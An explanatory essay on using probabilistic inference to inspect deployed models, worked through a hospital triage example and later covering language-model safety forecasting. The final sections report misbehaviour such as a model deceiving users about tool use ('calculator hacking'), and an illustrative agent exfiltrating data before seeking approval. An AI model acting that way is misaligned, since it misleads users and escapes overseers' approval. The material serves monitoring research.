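# Probabilistic inference for inspecting deployed machine learning models

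## What it means to ask a probability question of a deployed model

A machine learning model is a function whose numerical settings, called weights, come from training on data. An organisation deploys the model when it starts using it on real cases, such as sorting patients in an emergency department or answering customers in a chat window. In *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) put deployment last of four stages, after data management, training and verification, and include monitoring and updating in it. They also warn that the data a system gathers in operation will typically be "partial and imperfect" because of physical, time and financial constraints.

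Probabilistic inference means computing probabilities from a stated probability distribution, usually given some observations. An operator can use it to inspect a deployed model without changing the model's weights. Given a distribution over the inputs the model may receive, the operator can work out how often the output will break a rule, or what the model would probably have done with a measurement that nobody took.

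### A triage model with three inputs

Suppose a hospital runs a small model that decides which arriving patients need urgent attention. It takes three yes/no inputs: X1 (fever), X2 (low oxygen) and X3 (high lactate, a blood test that can indicate poor circulation). Its output is

$$f = \text{sigmoid}(-3.5 + X_1 + 2X_2 + 2X_3), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

a number between 0 and 1, and it flags the patient when f is at least 0.5. That happens exactly when the sum inside the brackets is zero or more.

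The hospital also needs a description of its patients. Let S be a patient's hidden severity, which nobody records and the model never receives. One patient in ten is severe, so P(S=1) = 0.1. The chances of fever, low oxygen and high lactate are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 for a severe patient, and 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 for anyone else. The three signs are independent given S, but they are correlated across all patients because severe illness tends to produce them together. This description is a naive Bayes model, and the triage model is a logistic regression. *What to Expect of Classifiers?* (Khosravi, Liang and colleagues, 2019) covers this pairing in detail.

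The probability of any complete input comes from adding the two cases of S. For a patient with all three signs it is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0219. The same sum for all eight possible inputs gives this table:

| Fever X1 | Low oxygen X2 | High lactate X3 | Probability | f | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5151 | 0.0293 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2379 | 0.0759 | no |
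| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.0639 | 0.1824 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0599 | 0.1824 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.0531 | 0.3775 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.0371 | 0.3775 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.0111 | 0.6225 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0219 | 0.8176 | yes |

The model flags a patient only when oxygen is low and lactate is high. Adding the last two rows, it flags 3.3% of arrivals.

### Evidence, property and query

The probability column is the *input distribution*, written p: it assigns a probability to every input the deployed model may receive. *Evidence*, written e, is the part of an input that someone has observed. A *property* is a yes/no test on the model's output, or on its input and output together, such as "the model flags the patient". A *query* is a quantity that the model, the input distribution and any evidence jointly determine. The commonest query is the probability that a property holds given the evidence:

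$$P(\text{property holds} \mid e) = \sum_x p(x \mid e) \sum_y M(y \mid x)\, \mathbf{1}[\varphi(x,y)]$$

Here x runs over complete inputs and y over outputs. M(y | x) is the probability that the model returns y for input x, and the last factor is 1 when the pair (x, y) passes the test φ and 0 when it fails. The triage model always returns the same output for the same input, so its inner sum is either 0 or 1. For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the outer sum.

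Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani (2024), in *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration*, use nearly this formula as a common form for many verification problems, including fairness and robustness to noise. They treat the input distribution as a model of the environment where the system will run, and they add a threshold k, so the operator asks whether the probability reaches k.

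Older verification methods work without probabilities. They either prove that a property never fails or produce a counterexample. The third row of the table, for example, shows that the triage model does not flag every patient with low oxygen. But that result is nearly useless to a hospital, which would want to know how often the model flags such patients. It does so with probability 0.033 / 0.15, or 22%. Morettin and his co-authors object more generally that, for some robustness properties, a guarantee over all inputs is unattainable whenever inputs close to the model's decision boundary have any probability, however small.

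We account for evidence by conditioning on it. For example, a patient has a fever and low oxygen, and the lactate result has not come back. One patient in ten is severe, and a severe patient shows both signs with probability 0.8 × 0.6, so the probability that a patient is severe and shows both signs is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.048. The probability that a patient is not severe and shows both signs is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.027. The chance that this patient is severe is therefore 0.048 / (0.048 + 0.027) = 0.64, up from 0.1 before the readings. The chance of high lactate also rises, from 0.13 in the general population to 0.64 × 0.4 + 0.36 × 0.1 = 0.292.

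The operator then averages over whatever is still unknown. Only two completions remain, one with high lactate and one with normal lactate. The model flags the patient only in the first, so the probability of a flag is the probability of high lactate, 0.292. The operator can also average the output f itself. This *expected prediction* is 0.292 × 0.8176 + 0.708 × 0.3775 = 0.506, and it is a different query with different uses.

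Many deployed systems use a cruder method, replacing the missing input with a typical value. Using the population average of 0.13 for lactate gives f = 0.440, below the flagging threshold, whereas the expected prediction lies just above it. Most of the difference arises because the population average doesn't account for what the fever and the oxygen reading imply about lactate. Using 0.292, the average given both, corrects this but gives 0.521, which is still slightly off because the sigmoid is nonlinear, so its output at the average input differs from its average output. Khosravi, Liang and their co-authors show that filling in means reproduces the expected prediction for a linear model with independent inputs, but not for logistic regression, even when the inputs are independent.

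### Where the uncertainty comes from

Missing inputs can be hard to foresee at training time. The same 2019 paper gives the example of doctors who use one classifier but choose to run different tests.

Noisy inputs are present but may be wrong. An oximeter can misread, so the recorded value is only evidence about the true one. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats such disturbances as random variables and computes a guaranteed range for the probability that a neural network's output stays within safe limits.

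When a question is about future inputs, there is no evidence yet about any particular case, and p has to describe the whole stream of cases to come. The 3.3% flag rate is a probability of this kind. A fairness check on a hiring model also involves future inputs, because it concerns people who have not yet applied.

A generative model adds randomness of its own. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can lead to many responses. The probability of one response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) holds the prompt fixed and defines the quantity of interest as the total probability of all complete responses that satisfy a property. An automatic check, which the paper calls an oracle, determines whether a response satisfies the property.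 This total is the inner sum in the formula above, now with an astronomical number of terms.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) separates the randomness in queries from the randomness in the model's outputs. For each query drawn from a deployment distribution, it defines an *elicitation probability*, the chance that a sampled output shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt with an elicitation probability of one in a thousand will produce no unwanted behaviour in a hundred samples about 90% of the time, so a tester who takes one response per prompt learns very little about which prompts are dangerous.

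Uncertainty about the weights is a separate problem. Bayesian neural networks put a probability distribution on the weights, so checking them means averaging over many possible networks. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, do not cover that task because a network typically has far more weights than inputs, which makes a distribution over the weights much harder to handle. An operator inspecting a deployed model usually has one set of weights in service and wants to know about that set.

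### Three grades of answer

Exact inference computes the value of the query without approximation. The eight-row table gives exactly 0.033 for the flag rate.

Sound bounds are lower and upper limits that are certain to contain the value. Suppose the hospital runs the model only on the four most common inputs, which together have probability 0.8768, and finds no flags among them. The model might flag all or none of the remaining inputs, which have probability 0.1232, so the flag rate lies between 0 and 0.1232. This interval is wide, but it is enough to show that the model flags fewer than 15% of patients. Many questions similarly ask only whether a probability is above or below a threshold. *BaB-prob* (2025) defines the verification problem as deciding whether a network meets a specification with at least a given probability. Wadhwa and colleagues bound the probability that a model's response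 to a prompt is acceptable. They label the prompt safe once the lower bound reaches the threshold, label it risky once the upper bound drops below the threshold, and leave it undecided until then.

An estimate comes from samples, so any bound on its error holds only with a stated confidence. If the hospital simulates 1,000 patients from p, about 33 will be flagged, and the observed rate will fall within roughly one percentage point of the true rate in 95% of such simulations. Boetius and colleagues call methods of this kind "probably sound". They acknowledge that giving up certainty makes these methods faster, but for high-risk uses they prefer bounds that are guaranteed to hold.

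A single result can also combine grades. Wadhwa and colleagues computed sound bounds for individual prompts, but drew the prompts at random from a distribution of adversarial contexts. Their main finding, that at least 42% of those contexts were risky for every task and all five models tested, therefore holds with 95% confidence rather than certainty.

An exact answer is exact only for the distribution p. If one patient in five were severe instead of one in ten, the triage model would flag 5.6% of arrivals, not the 3.3% correctly calculated under p.

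### Live requests and offline runs

The question about the patient awaiting a lactate result has to be answered in real time, because the evidence did not exist a few minutes ago and the answer is useful only if it arrives before the nurse acts. The overall flag rate involves no particular patient, so the hospital can compute it offline on a copy of the deployed weights, even if that takes all night.

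Many of the methods for neural networks make sense only offline. On a benchmark built from an aircraft collision-avoidance network, Boetius and colleagues report a mean running time of 21 seconds, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool. That is still far too slow for a request that must return within a second. Wadhwa and colleagues describe their result as a certificate about the weights, which a developer could publish with a model and an adopter could recompute for the prompts they expect to serve. They particularly have open-weight models in mind, because anyone who downloads one can remove the filters that a live service would place around it.

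Answers can sometimes be computed offline instead of live. Each of the three triage inputs is yes, no or unmeasured, so the hospital can compute answers for all 27 combinations in advance and look up the right one when a patient arrives. This becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Offline results also become out of date when the weights or the patient population change, and a system that keeps learning in operation may change its weights faster than anyone can recheck them.

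### Why not count the errors?

An alternative is to keep a log and count mistakes. This has the advantage of using real cases, so nobody has to assume a distribution. But counting mistakes requires the correct answers, called labels, and *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 works by Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), notes that labels are often unavailable while a system runs. Operators then use proxies instead, such as shifts in the input data. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) from the US standards institute NIST, describes validated methods for monitoring deployed AI as still at an early stage.

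Labels that do arrive may come too late. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reports that observation windows of 120 days or more are common when evaluating payment-fraud models. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) measured the effect of such delays in a simulated mental-health application with 300 new cases a day. It used an alarm set to go off when precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) fell by more than 5%. With instant labels, the alarm went off soon after the model began to degrade, but with realistic delays of months to years, it never went off before the simulation ended. The paper promotes its own pre-deployment test as the remedy, but the effect of the delay doesn't depend on whether that test works.

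In medicine, the label itself can be misleading. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) points out that a clinical system's recommendation may change the outcome later used to judge it. If the triage model flags a patient who then gets prompt treatment and recovers, the log may record the flag as a false alarm.

Logs also contain no failures that have yet to happen, and the number of matching cases in them falls quickly as questions become more specific. Khosravi, Choi and colleagues (2019), in *On Tractable Computation of Expected Predictions*, compared a model's predicted insurance costs for female smokers with one child in two regions of the United States. The dataset held four matching people in one region and three in the other. A distribution fitted to the whole dataset can still give an answer for such a small group, but the answer then depends on how good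 the fit is.

Confidence-based performance estimation, a common industry method, estimates a model's accuracy without labels by using the model's own output probabilities, which it assumes match real frequencies. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* notes that when the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, these estimates become biased, typically overstating the model's accuracy. Any inference without labels relies on a similar assumption, and real outcomes, even when they arrive late, remain the best way to check it.

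### The order of work

1. Write the monitoring question as a query, stating the evidence, the property and the number wanted.
2. Choose an input distribution and compare it with whatever data exist.
3. Find out how much computation an exact answer would take. Three yes/no inputs need eight rows; thirty would need more than a billion.
4. Decide whether the decision at hand requires an exact value, sound bounds or an estimate, and pick a method that can supply it.
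5. Run the computation, offline or within the live request, and repeat it when the weights or the incoming cases change.

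## Turning a monitoring question into a query

Operators usually start from a number on a dashboard. Naveed and colleagues categorized what people monitor and found that drift in the incoming data was the most common input-related item, at 18% of the monitored aspects in academic papers and 26% in gray literature such as blogs, preprints and tool documentation. Their catalogue of metrics also includes the percentage of missing values, the mean and variance of the predictions, gaps in outcome between groups, and hard safety rules, such as braking when an object comes within a set distance.

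Many alert rules are less carefully thought out than that list suggests. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, describes engineers who write rules from their own judgment, such as an alert when the share of premium accounts changes by more than ten percent, and often record their reasons only in chat threads or personal notes. Such a rule has a threshold but no stated link to a problem. To turn it into a query, the engineer has to write down what is already known about the case, what test the output must pass, and which summary would change a decision.

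Watching each input separately isn't enough either, because it misses correlations between inputs. *Monitoring and explainability of models in production* (Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues, 2020) calls this a fundamental drawback of single-variable metrics. In the triage model, fever, low oxygen and high lactate occur in 35%, 15% and 13% of arrivals. If those rates stayed the same but the signs occurred independently, the flag rate would fall from 3.3% to 0.15 × 0.13, or just under 2%, while every single-input chart stayed flat.

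### A catalogue of queries

In the formulas below, e is the evidence and m is the missing part of the input. With no evidence, m is the whole input. T is the decision threshold, which is 0.5 for the triage model. The decision on a completed input, d(e, m), is 1 if f(e, m) is at least T and 0 otherwise. The decision on an incomplete input, d(e), is 1 if the expected prediction μ(e) is at least T. For sequences, h is the history so far and τ(A) is the first future step at which event A occurs.

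| The operator's question | Query | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| What output should we expect? | Expected prediction | $\mu(e)=\sum_m p(m\mid e)\,f(e,m)$ |
| How widely could the output vary? | Variance | $\sum_m p(m\mid e)\,f(e,m)^2-\mu(e)^2$ |
| How often does a property φ hold? | Event probability | $\sum_m p(m\mid e)\,\mathbf{1}[\varphi(e,m)]$ |
| Do groups a and b get the good outcome equally often? | Demographic parity ratio | $P(d=1\mid G=a)\,/\,P(d=1\mid G=b)$ |
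| Would the missing values change the decision? | Same-decision probability | $\mathrm{SDP}(e)=\sum_m p(m\mid e)\,\mathbf{1}[d(e,m)=d(e)]$ |
| Which missing input Y should we measure next? | Expected same-decision probability | $\max_Y \sum_y p(y\mid e)\,\mathrm{SDP}(e,y)$ |
| What does the likeliest failure look like? | Most probable failing input | $\arg\max_m p(m\mid e)$ over the m that fail |
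| Will A occur within K steps? | Hitting probability | $P(\tau(A)\le K\mid h)$ |
| Will A come before B? | Ordering probability | $P(\tau(A)<\tau(B)\mid h)$ |

A separate kind of monitoring scores how unusual an input is, which needs only p and not the model.

### Averages, spreads and rates

The triage model's mean prediction over all arrivals is 0.115, the sum of each input's probability times f over the eight possible inputs. Averaging the inputs before applying the sigmoid gives an answer that is more than a third too low. The mean score inside the sigmoid is −3.5 + 0.35 + 2 × 0.15 + 2 × 0.13 = −2.59, and the sigmoid of −2.59 is 0.070. The sigmoid's nonlinearity only slightly distorted the output for the patient awaiting a lactate result, but the error is larger here because the few patients with high scores raise the true average.

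Khosravi and colleagues define the k-th moment of a model as the average of its output raised to the power k. The first moment is the mean, and the second moment minus the square of the first is the variance. For the triage model, the second moment is 0.0377, so the variance is 0.0377 − 0.0131 = 0.0246. The standard deviation is 0.157, which is larger than the mean and suggests that few patients get an output near the mean. More than half of arrivals get an output of 0.03, and about 2% get 0.82.

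A mean can therefore hide the cases that matter. A broken model that returned 0.115 for every patient would have the same mean as the working one, but it would never flag anybody, so the event probability would drop from 3.3% to zero. If the concern is whether the output crosses a decision threshold or a limit, the query should be the probability of crossing it. The mean is the right choice when costs add up in proportion to the output, as with predicted spending across thousands of insurance customers.

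### Comparing groups

Demographic parity compares how often two groups receive a favourable outcome, regardless of whether each person deserved it. Operators often divide the smaller rate by the larger and treat a result below 0.8 as a warning. This threshold comes from the "four-fifths" rule of thumb in US guidelines on employment discrimination. Practitioners call the ratio disparate impact, and Naveed and colleagues class it among the *outcome parity* measures, which need no labels. *Performance parity* measures, such as equal opportunity, compare how well the model does in each group and normally require labels.

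Suppose the hospital runs the same triage model at a second site where one patient in five is severe, and counts a flag as the favourable outcome because it brings faster care. The flag rates are 3.3% and 5.6%, so the ratio is 0.59 and the model fails the 0.8 test. At both sites, a severe patient has a 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% chance of a flag and anyone else has a 1% chance. The model therefore satisfies equal opportunity, which requires that people who need the good outcome get it equally often. The gap comes entirely from one site having sicker patients, and most doctors would want it to exist. In hiring or lending, where a difference in recorded qualifications may itself reflect past discrimination, the same gap could be what an operator should be looking for. An operator can't tell from the formula which of these situations applies.

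The hospital could compute the 24% without labels only because its input distribution includes the hidden severity S. The answer therefore depends on an assumption about how severity relates to the three signs, as well as on how often the signs occur.

### Would the decision stand?

The patient with a fever and low oxygen is still waiting for a lactate result. The expected prediction is 0.506, which leads to a flag. Filling in the most likely value, normal lactate, instead gives 0.378 and no flag. Neither number alone shows how easily the decision could change.

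Same-decision probability measures this directly. Adnan Darwiche and Arthur Choi proposed it in 2010 as a confidence measure for threshold decisions made from noisy sensors. Chen, Choi and Darwiche (2014), in *Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability*, give the definition in its usual form. A Bayesian network (a probability distribution built from local dependencies between variables) yields the probability of some hypothesis d given evidence e, and the user acts if that probability reaches T. For hidden variables H, the same-decision probability is

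$$\mathrm{SDP}(d,\mathbf{H},e,T)=\sum_{\mathbf{h}}\mathbf{1}[P(d\mid e,\mathbf{h})\ge T]\,P(\mathbf{h}\mid e).$$

In one example, two positive sensor readings put the probability of a hypothesis at 0.88, above the decision threshold of 0.6. Each sensor may be truthful, stuck on positive, or lying, which makes nine combinations. The probability of the hypothesis stays above the threshold in only four of them, but those four have a combined probability of 97.5%, so the decision is fairly safe.

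This formula covers decisions to act. Choi, Darwiche and Van den Broeck's *Optimal Feature Selection for Decision Robustness in Bayesian Networks* uses a two-sided version that counts any completion on the same side of the threshold as the current belief, so it also covers decisions not to act. The version in the table above adapts this to a classifier. In a Bayesian network, the belief given e is the average, over h, of the beliefs given e and h, because all these beliefs come from one distribution. But a deployed classifier and its input distribution come from different sources, so the operator has to state how the system decides when an input is missing. Using the expected prediction keeps the averaging property. If the system fills in missing values instead, the formula needs that system's own d(e).

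The waiting patient stays flagged only if lactate turns out high, so the same-decision probability equals the probability of high lactate, 0.292. The lactate result will therefore more likely than not reverse the current decision. If the hospital had filled in normal lactate and not flagged the patient, the same-decision probability would have been 0.708.

A low same-decision probability doesn't mean the flag is a mistake. This patient is severe with probability 0.64, and even a normal lactate result would only lower that to 0.54, because severe patients account for 0.0288 of that input's total probability of 0.0531. The model would then withdraw a flag that the hospital's own description of its patients supports. Same-decision probability compares the model's current decision with the one it would make with complete inputs. If that later decision is wrong, a current decision that matches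 it is wrong too.

Distance from the threshold is a poor substitute for the same-decision probability because it doesn't measure how far the unseen evidence could move the belief. Chen and colleagues describe two versions of an intrusion-detection network with a threshold of 0.5. In one, the belief in an intrusion is 0.775 and the same-decision probability is 0.781. In the other, the belief is only 0.599, but the same-decision probability is 1 because no readings from the remaining sensors could change the decision.

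The same-decision probability can depend heavily on the threshold T, a relationship Renooij (2018) studied in *Same-Decision Probability*. In the triage example, raising T from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the current decision to "no flag" because the expected prediction, 0.506, is now below the threshold. The decisions on the two completed inputs stay the same, so the same-decision probability rises from 0.292 to 0.708. An operator who sees a value like 0.292 should check whether the expected prediction is very close to the threshold.

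Checking missing inputs one at a time can also mislead. *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence* (2022) gives an example in which neither of two hidden variables can change the most likely answer alone, but a particular combination of both can. The same happens in the triage model for a patient with nothing measured yet, whose expected prediction is 0.115. Finding one abnormal sign raises it to 0.200 for fever, 0.377 for low oxygen or 0.383 for high lactate, none of which is enough for a flag. Finding any two raises it to between 0.506 and 0.752, which is enough. This is why the definition sums over whole combinations.

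The same calculation can also explain a decision on a complete input. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) fixes only some of the input values and finds how likely the classifier is to give the same output. For a patient with all three signs, fixing low oxygen and high lactate guarantees the flag. Fixing fever and high lactate keeps it with probability 0.37, and fixing fever and low oxygen keeps it with probability 0.29. A nurse who asks why this patient was flagged can therefore be told only about the oxygen and the lactate.

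### If the missing value never arrives

The same sums can also evaluate a policy. If the laboratory stops measuring lactate and the hospital flags patients based on the expected prediction, it will flag exactly those with both fever and low oxygen. The hospital would then flag 7.5% of arrivals, more than double the original rate.

Even with the extra flags, the model misses some patients it would have flagged with complete input. Patients with low oxygen and high lactate but no fever make up 1.1% of arrivals and a third of everyone the full model flags. Without lactate, their expected prediction is only 0.25, so they are not flagged. Filling in the likeliest value is worse, because normal lactate is the likeliest value for every combination of the other two signs, and the model would flag no one. A dashboard that reported only the percentage of missing values would show the same figure under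 both policies.

### Which input to measure next

Medicine has an older rule for deciding whether to test. *Sensitivity Analysis for Threshold Decision Making with Dynamic Networks* (2012) describes a model with two cut-offs on the probability of disease. The clinician withholds treatment below the lower cut-off, treats above the upper one, and orders a test in between. At each cut-off, the clinician is indifferent between the two neighbouring options. The rule determines when to look for more information, but not which test to use.

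The common approach is to pick the test that most reduces uncertainty. Choi and colleagues show how this can go wrong. A conference program chair accepts papers that have at least a 60% chance of being good, and would ideally read two reviews and an area chair's summary of them. She has time for only one of the three. The second review would reduce her uncertainty about the paper's quality the most, and the summary would reduce it the least. But a decision based on the summary matches the decision she would make from all three documents for 92% of papers, against 90% for either review. Choi and colleagues instead pick the test with the highest expected same-decision probability, which is the same-decision probability averaged over the test's possible results.

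The triage model produces a similar conflict. A patient has a fever, the other two signs are unknown, and there is time for one test. The expected prediction is 0.200, so the patient isn't flagged for now.

| Next step | Variance of f left on average | Flags the full model would not give | Flags the full model would give, but missed | Expected same-decision probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide now | 0.0425 | 0 | 6.3% | 0.937 |
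| Measure oxygen | 0.0169 | 15.2% | 0 | 0.848 |
| Measure lactate | 0.0189 | 10.6% | 0 | 0.894 |

The oxygen test removes more of the variance, but the lactate test gives better agreement with the full model because fewer of the patients it flags would have a normal reading on the remaining test. If the hospital cares about decisions, it should measure lactate.

But deciding now scores higher than either test. The change in expected same-decision probability, which Chen and colleagues call the *SDP gain*, is negative for both tests because the measure counts every disagreement equally. Doing nothing usually agrees with the full model, which flags only 6.3% of feverish patients, but it misses all of those patients. Measuring lactate beats deciding now if a missed flag counts more than about 1.7 times as much as a needless one, and few hospitals would set the weight lower than that. For rare,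 serious failures, an operator should weight the two kinds of disagreement before maximising the score.

### The most probable failure

An engineer sometimes needs an example to reproduce more than a rate. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Boyd, Showalter and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes queries that compute a probability from *assignment queries*, which look for the most likely setting of the unknown variables. Restricting an assignment query to inputs that pass a test, or to inputs that fail it, gives the most likely input in that group.

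The most likely flagged input is (1, 1, 1), where all three signs are present. Its probability is 0.0219, two-thirds of the total flag rate. The most likely case in which the model fails to flag a severe patient is fever and low oxygen with normal lactate, which has probability 0.0288. This case is much more useful to show a clinician, who might reasonably ask why the model puts so much weight on one blood test.

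The most probable failure case accounts for a large share of failures when a model has three inputs, but it may account for very few when the model has hundreds, so fixing it may barely change the failure rate. An assignment query therefore complements the event probability but can't replace it.

### Questions about sequences

Agents and language models produce their output step by step, so an operator often wants to know when something will happen. Boyd and colleagues studied autoregressive models, which give a probability distribution for the next event given all previous events. Their example questions include whether a user will open one app before another, and how soon a sentence beginning "In my opinion" will end. They write each question as a set of acceptable future sequences and add up the probabilities of those sequences.

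The set for "A first occurs at step k" contains the sequences with no A in the first k − 1 steps and A at step k. Adding the probabilities of these sets for k = 1 to K gives the chance that A occurs within K steps. The set for "A before B" contains the sequences in which neither event occurs for some number of steps and then A occurs. A query can also ask for exactly n occurrences of A in K steps. The number of sequences in these sets generally grows exponentially with K, so operators usually have to bound or estimate the probabilities.

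Similar-sounding questions can have very different answers. For example, suppose that at every step an agent (a program in which a model chooses actions) has a 1% chance of sending data outside the company's network, event A, and a 4% chance of asking a person for approval, event B. In real agents, these probabilities change with the history, but constant ones make the arithmetic easier to follow.

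- The chance of A at step 10 is 1%.
- The chance that A occurs for the first time at step 10 is 0.99⁹ × 0.01, or 0.9%.
- The chance of A within ten steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%.
- The chance that A comes before B, with no time limit, is 0.01 / 0.05, or 20%.

If approval is the safeguard, the 20% is the figure that matters, and a monitor that reports the 1% understates the problem by a factor of twenty. Limiting the ordering question to ten steps gives 8.0%. Boyd and colleagues note that stopping early gives a lower bound, because it leaves out longer sequences in which A comes first.

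These formulas treat A as one event or a set of events in the model's vocabulary, but a harm in text seldom fits that description. A leaked password may span several tokens, and the same token can be harmless in another sentence. The operator then needs a separate check on the whole sequence, and the accuracy of that check limits the accuracy of the query.

### Conditioning on the wrong event

The most common mistake with conditional probabilities is to reverse them. A hospital manager who wants to know whether the model catches severe illness needs the probability that a severely ill patient is flagged, which is 24%. The probability that a flagged patient is severely ill is 0.024 / 0.033, or 73%, and using that number instead might falsely reassure the manager.

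Averaging over too broad a group causes a similar problem. Leest and colleagues point out that failures often occur in small parts of the input space and don't show up in global metrics. Of all the patients the model doesn't flag, 8% are severe cases. Adding fever and low oxygen to the evidence restricts the query to unflagged patients with both, and 54% of them are severe cases.

A missing measurement can be evidence too. If somebody chose whether to measure lactate, "lactate unknown" is an incomplete description of the evidence. The calculation for the waiting patient assumes the lactate value is missing by chance. Suppose instead that nurses order the test for 80% of severe patients and 20% of others, based on an impression of illness that the three signs don't capture. A patient with fever and low oxygen for whom nobody ordered the test is then severe with probability 0.31, down from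 0.64. The chance of high lactate falls to 0.19 and the expected prediction to 0.46, so the flag disappears. If the test was ordered and the result is merely late, severe illness becomes more likely and the expected prediction rises to 0.54.

### Testing for the wrong property

A query can be computed correctly and still have little to do with the harm. Leest and colleagues distinguish *verification*, which checks whether the assumptions made during development still hold, from *validation*, which checks whether the model achieves its purpose. In their example, page visits by younger users drop suddenly, triggering a drift alert on a model that predicts which customers will leave. The same alert could come from a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers, which would make the change harmless, from a competitor's sale, which might mean the model needs retraining, or from a fault in the data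 pipeline, which an engineer would need to fix.

The triage flag rate doesn't measure whether the model flags the right patients. A model that flagged a random 3.3% of arrivals would pass any test of the flag rate. Staff may still like it because it is easy to compute and helps them predict their workload. The hospital's main fear is that a severe patient will be left waiting, and the closest query to that is the probability that a severe patient goes unflagged, which is 0.76. This query leaves out what happens after the model runs. A nurse may spot the patient anyway, or may ignore a flag during a busy shift. To include either possibility, the hospital would have to extend its distribution to cover how nurses respond.

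## Choosing the probability distribution over inputs

The hospital needs seven numbers about its patients to fill in its table of eight input probabilities, and it can't get them from the triage model. A classifier learns the probability of a label given the features. In *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, Peharz (2026) points out that this doesn't determine how likely one feature is given the others. The operator therefore needs a second model of the inputs themselves.

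### Where the numbers come from

The simplest input distribution is a log of past traffic in which every record has equal weight. It preserves the correlations in the real cases without requiring assumptions about how the inputs relate. But it gives probability zero to any input that isn't in the log, and conditioning on detailed evidence leaves few records. For example, among 1,000 logged arrivals, only about 11 would have low oxygen and high lactate without fever.

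A fitted model fills these gaps by assuming some structure. With thirty yes/no signs, a naive Bayes model needs 61 numbers to cover more than a billion possible inputs, but it assumes that the signs are independent once severity is known. If pneumonia causes both fever and low oxygen, the assumption is false, and the model may understate how often the two signs occur together.

Engineers can measure sensor errors on a test bench before any patient arrives. Suppose an oximeter is right 95% of the time, whether oxygen is low or normal. This is the probability of a reading given the patient's true state, but the operator usually wants the probability of the true state given the reading. Since 15% of arrivals have low oxygen, a "low" reading is correct with probability 0.1425 / (0.1425 + 0.0425), or 77%. Applying the measured error rate directly to the reading would give 95%, which is correct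 only if low and normal oxygen are equally common among arrivals.

Experts can also specify the conditions of use. Morettin and colleagues make the input distribution part of the formal requirement, alongside the property that the system must satisfy. A buyer and a supplier could then agree on the distribution before testing, and could include conditions that no log covers, such as those at a clinic that hasn't opened. When nobody has an informed distribution, they use a uniform one. This would be a bad default for the triage model, because it makes the rarest combination of signs as common as having no signs, and gives a flag rate of 25% instead of 3.3%.

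### Distributions over prompts

Nobody can write a convincing formula for the distribution of prompts people type into a chatbot, so developers either generate prompts with another model or reuse real ones. Jones and colleagues generated theirs by asking a language model to write requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. They assume in their forecasts that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as queries in testing. They note that data from a beta test can partly correct a mismatch between the two but can't account for changes over time. It is also unknown how generated requests relate to how often real users ask for such things. Developers can therefore use them to test how a model holds up against attackers who resemble the generator, but not to estimate its failure rate in ordinary traffic.

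Real conversations can give such a rate. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They drew user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations and cut each conversation off after the chosen message. A candidate model then wrote the next reply, and a second language model graded it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing disallowed sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. The team used the share of replies showing each kind of misbehaviour as the forecast of its rate after release, then graded real traffic in the same way for comparison. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, with identifying details removed.

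OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Williams and his co-authors also compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests for disallowed content, which use prompts that caused trouble in the past. In the 13 cases where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 and the existing tests in 7.

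It was harder to beat a much simpler forecast, which assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It came closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need forecasts for these categories, although nobody knows beforehand which ones they will be. The team revised its GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes, so they were not strictly pre-deployment forecasts.

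The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. To see whether outdated prompts were responsible, the team ran GPT-5.4 in the simulator on conversations from both its own deployment and its predecessor's. The change of conversations mattered less than expected, and most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulator and the live service. With a perfectly realistic simulator, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

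The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent private prompts to 2.44 when the team repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. That is probably accurate enough for outside auditors, who can't see private logs, to rank risks roughly. The private sample was also incomplete, as it left out business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and conversations with attached files. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

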